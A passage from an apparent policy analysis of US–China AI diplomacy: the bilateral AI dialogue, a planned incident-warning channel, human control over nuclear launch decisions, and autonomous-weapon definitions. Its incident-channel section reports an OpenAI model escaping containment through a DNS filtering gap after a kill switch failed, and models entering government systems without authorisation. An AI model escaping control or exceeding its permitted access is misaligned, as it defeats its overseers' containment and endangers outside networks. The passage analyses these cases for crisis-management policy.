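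The texts are deliberately closer to each other than the two governments' accounts of Woodside were in 2023. Both now mention AI's benefits as well as its risks, which moves the American position towards the Chinese one. Mentioning the benefits may also have made the dialogue easier for Trump to support, because he could discuss the dangers without appearing to regard AI mainly as a threat.

Both texts provide for a "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the first. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) even calls it the "next round". The Chinese list does not specify which agencies should take part, how senior the officials should be or how often they should meet. It also does not specify whether the AI Dialogue is part of the trade consultations, as the Commerce Ministry had implied two days earlier. Crisis communication between the two armed forces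 appears separately, after the eight numbered items.

None of this contradicts Trump's wish to leave AI as it was, because governments can exchange views and warn each other about accidents without restricting any models. Xi spoke of human control, but his government's list contains no limit on AI development, so Trump's claim about China's position was more plausible than Xi's speech suggests. CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

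### Shenzhen and "minimum guardrails"

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue, whose aims included preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

On 16 November, reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about an agreement between the United States and nine other countries on AI supply chains. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common property of humanity and that countries should not divide it along ideological lines or form closed groups, according to China News Service (2026). On the summit, she said only that the two sides were in contact. Washington announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced AI chips the same day.

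Trump and Xi met on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump then told NBC that they shared a strong interest in superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the source of these quotations, bases its headline claim of an agreement on Trump's interview and quotes no Chinese confirmation.

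Trump's position had still shifted somewhat since September, when he wanted AI left alone. It is hard to tell how far, because on the same day he said that he opposed "strong regulations" meant to control or suppress superintelligence and would not allow them. The remarks are compatible if he meant very light measures. These might include the incident channel and the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent reported the next day. Neither would require an American company to test a model more thoroughly or delay its release.

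Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The leaders' public positions had thus changed little since Washington. According to BigGo Finance, Xi said that the overall US–China relationship had been generally stable over recent months and was improving, and called the effort to build it "an unprecedented, pioneering undertaking".

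### The promised November exchange and the Miami summit

There is no known public record of a working session of the dialogue in November. EconoTimes reported that the session was still pending on 17 November, two days before the presidents met. By early December, neither government was known to have released a readout or announced a date or list of participants. The think tank Brookings scheduled an online discussion for 23 November on how the two countries were taking the dialogue and the incident channel forward. Its announcement, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), mentions no completed session.

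Officials may have met without announcing it, since the trade teams have discussed AI before, in New York, and published almost nothing about the content. The session may also have been delayed. Or the governments may regard the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since the September texts did not specify a meeting of experts. If that conversation was the exchange, both governments kept their word, but a brief discussion that left "minimum" undefined would not have accomplished what Bessent described, such as comparing methods for testing models before release.

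The trade body that the two governments were setting up at the same time held its first meeting on 13 November, and the two countries began identifying goods for tariff cuts worth about $30 billion on each side, according to BigGo Finance. Officials can measure a tariff cut and announce it to farmers and exporters. An exchange about AI risk offers them no similar reward, and its first task, agreeing on what to discuss, is harder.

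The presidents' next chance to discuss AI again would be the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September each had said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting, and Trump had since gone to Shenzhen. As of early December, neither government had published an AI agenda for Miami or said whether officials from the dialogue would meet there.

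## The channel for warning of AI incidents

So far the incident channel has only been promised. As of early December 2026, neither government was known to have announced that the line was working, who would answer it or what would count as an incident.

The channel is meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, describes how this could happen with AI agents, models that use software and the internet to carry out tasks on their own. If a laboratory's safeguards were lax, its agents might break into the other country's power grid or banks. The victim would see an intrusion from American or Chinese machines and could not tell that nobody had ordered it. The danger is greatest where those networks also serve nuclear forces. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy review suggests Washington might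 use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks of strategic scale. A prompt message from the government whose company had lost control could give the victim a reason to wait before retaliating.

### From proposal to agreement in principle

Outside experts had also suggested a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Bessent proposed an American version to He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent described the system as a means of communication, not a treaty. He said moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

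At first only the Americans said that China had agreed to the channel. Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily) in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (roughly, "China and US to resume AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen", 2026). He hoped they would reach a common view of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but Chinese officials did not describe the mechanism, and Xinhua's report did not address the proposal. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel on 26 September, after Xi's state visit.

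The confirmation left the details open. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, warning that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

According to EconoTimes, Bessent's speech on 10 November described a line for each government to quickly alert the other when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. That description leaves out the opposite case, in which a government sees strange activity on its networks and asks whether the other country's model is responsible. A government under apparent attack would probably want to ask this first.

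The Shenzhen summit nine days later seems to have added little. Xinhua reported Xi's call for more communication on AI safety risks but didn't mention the channel. Neither did AsiaOne in its report of the interview in which Bessent listed the trip's achievements.

The most detailed Chinese ideas come from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Its article after the New York talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggests that they first agree on a shared scale of severity, including a definition of serious loss of control, and then decide which events to report, how quickly, with what information,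 and what should happen if one side stays silent.

Officials may not hold all these views, but the article gives a different reason for having a channel. It argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which depends on reports. That would require regular reports of fairly small failures, as in aviation safety, whereas Bessent proposed an alarm for national security emergencies. The two purposes need different reporting thresholds and probably different staff. Consequences for failing to report would also be hard to reconcile with Kratsios's warning, because they would make a voluntary message mandatory.

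### From detection to response

For a warning to work, someone has to detect the incident, the company involved has to tell its government, officials have to assess it and send a message, and the other government has to respond. The two governments have publicly settled very little of this.

The company will usually be the one to detect an incident, because outsiders cannot see what a model does inside the company's computers. The public texts don't mention detection. OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it disclosed six incidents in mid-September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But Al-Sayed notes that some of the year's breaches came to light only months afterwards, too late for any warning.

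The company must then tell its government. Al-Sayed describes American federal regulation as light, with companies only encouraged to share their models. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball reports that by early October companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework set out by Trump. States have gone further. A 2025 California law requires developers of frontier models to report certain critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. That is far too slow for a crisis, and the report goes to the state instead of the federal government. Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, although it is unclear whether a model escaping from a test would count. The Chinese government may therefore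 learn of an accident at home sooner than the American government would.

Officials would next have to decide whether the event warrants a warning, but neither government has named the agency that would do this. In Washington, the Treasury negotiated the channel, the Commerce Department employs the people who test models, and the intelligence agencies would want to be involved if the event looked like hacking. The governments have not published a threshold for warnings either. Bessent's proposal referred to national security events, his November speech referred to "serious" incidents, and the joint wording of September says only "incidents". A high threshold could exclude an event whose seriousness becomes clear only later, while a low one might produce so many reports that officials stopped reading them closely.

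The two sides agree that a warning should go directly from one government to the other. They have not announced whether it would be a phone call or a text, who would be on duty at night, or how soon after an incident it should arrive.

The response to a warning is the least known part of the channel. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for a warning and a common understanding of how to react to one. He fears that one side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. The recipient could at least confirm receipt. It might also search its own networks, ask questions, or tell its armed forces that an intrusion might be accidental.

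### An illustration: the OpenAI escape of September 2026

A real accident shows how these stages might work, although nothing public suggests that either government considered sending a warning about it. On 20 September, the day Bessent made his proposal in Manhattan, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and that the company's kill switch failed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

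Under Bessent's original wording, the event would probably not have required a warning if the model's access stayed limited and it harmed nobody outside the company. It would fit Yuyuan Tantian's proposal much better, because the article specifically mentions models that run out of control or escape. However, OpenAI may not have known in the first hours what the model had done online. A warning would have been most useful then, but officials would have had the least evidence that the event was serious.

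Two other OpenAI incidents suggest a clearer test for when one government should warn the other. During an internal exercise in June, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). If a model entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, Washington would have a strong reason to tell Beijing even if the model took nothing. A rule that governments must report any unauthorised entry by a model into the other country's systems would be easier to apply than "national security event". It would not cover an escaped model that had not yet reached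 those systems, so the two sides might add a second rule for models that remain outside their developer's control.

Only OpenAI could have started the process. The channel connects governments, so the company would have had to tell an American agency, which would then have decided whether to contact Beijing. California's reporting rule might not have applied. It generally covers loss of control only when someone is killed or injured, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

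A useful warning could have been short. American officials could have told Beijing when the model reached the internet, whether it was still active, which network addresses it had used and whether it had contacted any machine in China. They could also have said that the company had stopped training and named someone to answer questions. They would not have needed to describe the model's abilities, its design or how OpenAI monitors it. Whether to describe the DNS gap is a harder question. If other laboratories had the same weakness, a description would help Chinese engineers fix theirs, but it could also help an attacker until American companies had closed the gap. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. The time and the network addresses would fit that description, and officials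 could wait to describe the gap until engineers had repaired it.

With a warning, Beijing could have searched Chinese networks for traffic from those addresses and asked Chinese laboratories to check their own filters. If its cyber defenders had already noticed something odd, they would have had an innocent explanation to test. Chinese officials could also have used the news to embarrass the United States, or told Chinese companies that a competitor had stopped training. But OpenAI's own incident report became public within about a week, so a warning would have given Beijing only a few days' advantage in doing either, and its benefit would also have been small. A warning would matter more if an accident moved faster or the company did not publish.

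OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet. The company says a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If the system works, it will do more to prevent this kind of accident than any message to Beijing, which is meant for cases where such controls fail.

### How a warning could fail

**Companies may not report.** Al-Sayed considers this the main weakness of any channel modelled on the centres that Washington and Moscow use for arms-control notices. Those centres report what the governments themselves have done, whereas private companies hold the information about frontier AI. She concludes that such a channel is pointless without state regulation of AI companies. That seems too strong, because OpenAI disclosed several incidents itself and a voluntary report can still produce a warning. But governments can't plan around disclosures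 that a company is free to withhold, and going public can have legal consequences. After the attack on Hugging Face, California began investigating OpenAI and later subpoenaed it, as Duball reports. Another company might therefore disclose less. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, particularly if prompt reporting led to lighter penalties. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first while federal cooperation remained slow. California can't run a national warning line, but it could at least improve reporting by its own companies.

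**Governments may fear exposing weakness.** A warning reveals to a rival that a laboratory's safeguards failed, and perhaps how. Short messages with agreed contents would limit what each side reveals, and the other side would probably discover some incidents anyway. That is more likely for American accidents, which companies have often made public, than for Chinese ones, which Beijing might hope to keep secret. If Washington sent several warnings and received none, it would have trouble telling whether Chinese laboratories were safer or Chinese officials were hiding accidents. It might then stop sending warnings.

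**Alerts may be false or manipulative.** A state could carry out a deliberate cyberattack and then blame a runaway model. It could also invent an incident to see how the other side's defenders react. If an alert included network addresses and times, the recipient could compare it with its own records, so a crude invention would risk exposure. A false claim that a model had run away would be much harder to disprove, because the sender would hold the relevant logs and could alter them. The recipient should therefore treat an alert as one piece of evidence and maintain its defences while it checks. An honest false alarm does less harm, as long as the sender corrects it quickly.

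**The other side may not answer.** The two countries already have emergency lines, but these lines have a poor record. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said in 2021 that when the Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. China also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

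The best-known refusal came on 4 February 2023. An American fighter had just shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The line was available, so better equipment would not have helped. Chinese leaders chose not to talk because a call might have seemed to accept the shootdown.

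Some important calls have gone through, but in those cases the Chinese side had something to gain by listening. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021. Milley later told senators that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an American attack, and that he had called to reassure them.

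An AI warning would often resemble Milley's calls more than Austin's, because the caller would be admitting a failure at home and offering information the recipient needed to protect itself. A written message would also help, because a duty officer could receive it without a minister deciding whether to take a call. Al-Sayed describes the American and Russian centres as working around the clock with short messages in fixed formats, a system that grew out of earlier US–Soviet hotline and accident agreements. A written warning can arrive even during a political quarrel, although leaders may still ignore it.

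These advantages mostly disappear when the victim makes the call. If Chinese officials traced an intrusion to an American laboratory and asked Washington to explain, American officials might fear that any answer would amount to a confession. Chinese officials would have the same worry if the roles were reversed. If the two governments agreed to acknowledge every inquiry within a fixed time, without accepting blame, silence would be harder to excuse.

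A planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces, which ABC News reported in September, might cover part of this problem. Neither government has explained how it would connect to the AI channel. An intrusion into a military network could lead officials to use both lines at once, and those on one might not know what those on the other had said.

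## Human control over nuclear and other military decisions

The two governments' clearest agreement on military AI is a single sentence about nuclear weapons. After Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House wrote that both accepted "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the same words in its English text. Both governments put the sentence in a paragraph about AI, but the sentence itself doesn't mention AI, so read literally it would also forbid a much simpler automatic trigger.

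Both accounts then cover other military uses of AI, in similar wording that does not rule out any of them. The Americans wrote that the leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", while the Chinese wrote of "a prudent and responsible attitude".

### How Beijing came to agree

The United States had made a broader promise two years earlier. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the American, British and French governments said they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers the warnings and analysis that a leader receives before deciding and the work of the crews who carry out the order, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself.

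The Biden administration wanted China to make a similar promise but failed at first. At Woodside in November 2023, the two sides did not set up formal discussions on AI in nuclear command, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Instead, Sullivan was to keep talking to Wang Yi. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation at the Geneva talks in May 2024, said a month later that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces there, The Washington Times (2024) reported. In September 2024, China also declined to endorse a Seoul conference's document on military AI, which repeated the "informing and executing" language almost word for word.

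Two months later Xi accepted the sentence in Lima. According to the White House transcript, when a reporter asked whether Beijing's position had changed, Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese and said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. He later wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Besides Beijing's usual suspicion of American proposals, Sullivan cites Russia's opposition to similar language in international bodies, which meant that agreeing with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

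Sullivan explains China's hesitation better than its eventual agreement. The change in wording probably helped. The Lima text dropped Seoul's references to informing and executing, which could have restricted how China builds its warning systems. Beijing could also present the Lima sentence as a bargain between equals, whereas in Seoul it would have been endorsing other countries' text.

### From sensor to launch order

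Following a nuclear warning through the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems shows how much the sentence covers. The American version is fairly well known. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars confirm the missile's path some minutes later. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado judge whether the warning is genuine. If they believe it is, military leaders join a call with the president, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options.

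In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president reads out a code that proves his identity, and a command centre sends a short encrypted order to crews in missile silos, submarines and aircraft. The crews check the order against their own codes before they launch. A missile from the other side of the world takes about half an hour to arrive. Officers need some of that time to assess the warning, and the order takes time to go out, so the president may have ten minutes or less to decide.

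China has published far less about its own procedure. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and a launch order would presumably come from there. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so in principle its leaders could wait until an attack had landed before responding. However, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe new satellites, radars and missile silos that would let China launch as soon as it detected an attack. If China is heading that way, its leaders will depend more on machines to detect incoming missiles quickly and correctly.

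AI could be used at every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Tell missiles apart from fires, reflected sunlight or space rockets | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether an attack has begun | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate the probability of an attack | No |
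| Advice | Commanders present options to the leader | Draft and rank strike plans, and predict the enemy's response | No |
| Decision | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Decide in the leader's place | Yes |
| Transmission | A coded order travels to the crews | Reroute messages around damaged links and detect forgeries | Only if a fault created an order that nobody gave |
| Execution | Crews check the order and launch | Replace some or all of the crew | Probably not |

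The sentence therefore protects one of the six stages. That stage is the most important, but the leader has very little time and must rely almost entirely on information from the earlier stages.

A false alarm in September 1983 shows why those stages matter. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the report was false. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov worked at the assessment stage, so the Soviet Union could have replaced him with software and still complied with the Lima sentence, as long as a person in Moscow made the final decision.

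A modern AI system might well have handled that alarm better than the Soviet software did, because it could compare more sensors and engineers could train it to recognise sunlight. But developers have no examples of a real nuclear attack to train a model on, so they have to rely on simulations and can't know how the model would treat an event the simulations left out. People also tend to accept a machine's answer when they are short of time, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A president told that a well-tested system puts the probability of attack at 98 per cent would still control the decision, but would need unusual confidence to disagree.

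The broader 2022 promise would address some of this because it requires people to be involved in the actions that inform the decision, but it wouldn't keep AI out of those actions. American commanders have said publicly that they want AI to help them plan and process warning data, while leaving the decision to people.

AI used outside the nuclear system can also make nuclear war more likely, even if humans make every nuclear decision. China hides some of its missiles by moving them around on trucks. If American models became good enough at finding those trucks in satellite images, Chinese commanders might fear losing the missiles in a conventional war and want permission to use them sooner.

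### A promise that nobody can check

Neither government can verify that the other is keeping the promise. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo can't show what software a command centre is running. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and what they learnt would help their own side attack those systems. Even a thorough inspection would be out of date after the next software update. An officer's presence wouldn't prove human control if the officer had orders to approve whatever the system recommended.

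In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, supports the Lima statement as a sensible step. But he argues that it is no template for harder agreements, because China would be unlikely to keep a promise that slowed its AI development, and nobody could verify that it had. He thinks most agreements about AI will fail for this reason. In his view, nuclear launch is "likely a class of one", the only military use in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

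That argument also explains why the Lima promise may hold without inspections. A leader who let a machine decide on nuclear war would give up the most important power of the office. Neither Biden nor Xi had shown any wish to do so, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of it. If neither government wants to hand over that decision, they have little reason to cheat.

In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover called the promise a big victory for Biden, but that overstates its importance, since it changed nobody's plans. Sullivan more modestly said that governments had to "start somewhere" with basic principles, and that the greater long-term danger was two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in this area.

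The promise may also be useful inside each government. A general worried about a surprise attack might one day propose a system that retaliates automatically if the leadership is dead. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, though it seems to have kept a few officers in the process. Opponents of such a proposal in Beijing or Washington could now point out that their president had publicly promised the opposite. This would help particularly in China, where officials can rarely cite a court or a hostile legislature. The promise adds less in the United States, because Congress wrote a policy of human control over nuclear decisions into a defence law in December 2024.

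The promise also offers a little reassurance, but Xi's approval of the wording isn't enough to reassure American planners who worry about an automatic Chinese launch. The conversations it makes possible may help them more, because American officials can now ask their Chinese counterparts how human control works in practice without first having to argue that it matters.

Those conversations seem to have made little progress. Asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." A year later, on 1 December 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and China abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. The resolution demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the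 United Nations. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025).

The American vote against the resolution doesn't prove that Trump opposes human control over missile launches. Britain and France also voted no, three years after promising human control themselves, which suggests that they objected to the resolution and not to the principle. The agreement between the United States and China is still narrow. In Lima, both accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither supported the UN resolution, which applied to entire command systems.

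### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Outside the nuclear field, the two governments define autonomous weapons differently. The American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but their design must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases.

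In papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, most fully in 2022, China listed five characteristics of the weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon is lethal, works without any human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of the circumstances or the target, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expected. China considers other autonomous weapons acceptable if people can control and suspend them and their use complies with the laws of war.

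Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over an area for two hours and destroy any radar it finds. Under the American definition, this is an autonomous weapon because the drone selects which radar to attack. The Pentagon would have to review it but could well approve it, because a commander had used judgment in choosing the area, time and type of target. Under the Chinese definition, the drone would probably be acceptable because it attacks only radars and an operator could call it back.

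If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, hardly any army would want an unacceptable weapon, because it would kill indiscriminately and commanders couldn't stop it. China can therefore support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. The American position is less attractive as a slogan but, at least on paper, applies to more weapons. Its weakness is that the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough.

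This difference makes a phrase such as "human control" easy for both governments to endorse. An American official could take it to mean that a commander thought carefully before launching the drone, while a Chinese official might take it to mean that someone can still switch the drone off. Neither would necessarily expect a person to approve each target, though most people outside government would probably assume the phrase requires this.

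### Declarations and conferences

The United States tried to gather support for its approach through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, asks governments to test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train users to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also included a promise to keep humans in control of informing and executing nuclear decisions, but American officials removed it from the revised text that November. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

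A separate series of conferences, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in the Netherlands in the same month. Both countries endorsed the first REAIM document, a short and general call to action. At the second conference, in Seoul, the United States endorsed a more specific text that mentioned nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

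| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Launched it | Has not endorsed it |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
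| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Voted against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China has fairly consistently supported general principles while avoiding specific texts, especially ones that Washington or its allies have drafted. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) noted that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons or abstained, including China, were investing heavily in military AI.

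The American position changed under the Trump administration. The resolution on military AI that the United States opposed in December 2025 passed by 167 votes to 5 and did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva. The American delegation warned that such a resolution could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The administration took the same line in talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The text leaves open whether future measures would be binding. It is unclear how much the Political Declaration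 still means now that the government that wrote it objects to milder documents.

Neither defence ministry has announced a discussion of military AI with the other, though the two armed forces have regular contacts. In its account of the Lima meeting, the White House welcomed renewed defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and conversations between regional commanders, but did not connect any of these with AI. The September 2026 agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications, which CBS News reported alongside the incident channel, doesn't mention AI in weapons either. Officers may have raised the subject privately, but in public only presidents, diplomats and, since 2026, a treasury secretary have handled it.

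### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent made the newest and broadest claim on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military uses of AI (which the administration calls "SI"). In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he describes the agreement in more than one way. He said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

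These are different rules. The first would cover every military decision, down to a single shot. American warships already carry guns that, in automatic mode, can track and fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could react. Read strictly, the first rule would forbid these guns, which the US Navy has used for decades. The last would require only that a person start the operation, so a general could order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, and it would be unfair to read his words like a contract, but nobody has published anything more precise.

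The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't include any of the versions. In Xinhua's report, Xi's call for AI to stay under human control comes after drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud in a list of subjects for cooperation. The report has Trump mentioning "super intelligence" only as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. It names four Chinese officials who attended, none of them from the armed forces.

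Xi had said much the same at the White House in September, according to Xinhua. Bessent may therefore have heard Xi's usual line about human control, to which Trump agreed, and taken it as a promise about weapons. Alternatively, the presidents may have discussed weapons and Beijing may have preferred not to publish that, perhaps because its military had not approved any wording.

As of early December, the only account of the Shenzhen understanding came from an American official, who described it from memory, and neither government had published a joint text. After Lima, both governments had published the same sentence within about a day, which made it clear that officials had negotiated it. Xinhua reported that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship. That plan could include a sentence on military AI.

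If Beijing confirmed it, McGuire's claim that nuclear launch is a unique case would need to be reconsidered. But the weaker versions of Bessent's rule would not contradict him, because they would let both militaries use AI for nearly everything except the order to begin.

### Minab and the meaning of "involved"

Requiring humans to be "involved" in military decisions might rule out little, as a strike in Iran shows. The US–Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and in its first 24 hours the American armed forces used a system called Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and choose targets. One strike in the war hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored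 warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His first statement describes how the system is supposed to work. He could hardly vouch for what the officers did that day, since he didn't know whether Claude had been used.

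The Pentagon had not released its findings on the case by 26 November, so the public record doesn't show whether Maven suggested the school as a target, merely displayed a target that someone had chosen earlier, or played no part. It also doesn't show who received the warnings or how long anyone spent checking the building.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so there may have been much more time for each one. Still, an officer who has a few minutes and sees a building marked as military is unlikely to find out that the record is years old, unless the system displays its age or somebody else objects.

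If Amodei's description was right and an officer approved the strike, it would have complied with every version of Bessent's rule, because a person took part in the decision and people at the highest level had launched the operation. It would probably have satisfied the American directive too, because the directive concerns weapons that choose targets after activation, whereas Maven helps people choose them beforehand. The Chinese definition of unacceptable weapons would not apply. If the reports about the causes are correct, a rule that might have saved the children would have dealt with procedural matters, such as how recently someone had checked each target, who had to read a warning, and how many strikes one officer could approve in an hour.

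People made this kind of mistake long before they used AI. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its analysts had meant to target a Yugoslav military supply office but had used outdated maps and databases that did not show the embassy's location. Beijing did not believe this explanation, largely because people had approved the target at every step, and it found it hard to accept that so many trained people had missed the error.

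Blaming a machine for an accidental attack could conflict with any promise that people will always be involved. If an American or Chinese weapon hit the other country's forces by mistake, the government responsible would want to say that a machine had made the error. The other side could answer that, according to the presidents' agreement, a human must have made the decision.

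## Preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists as a shared interest

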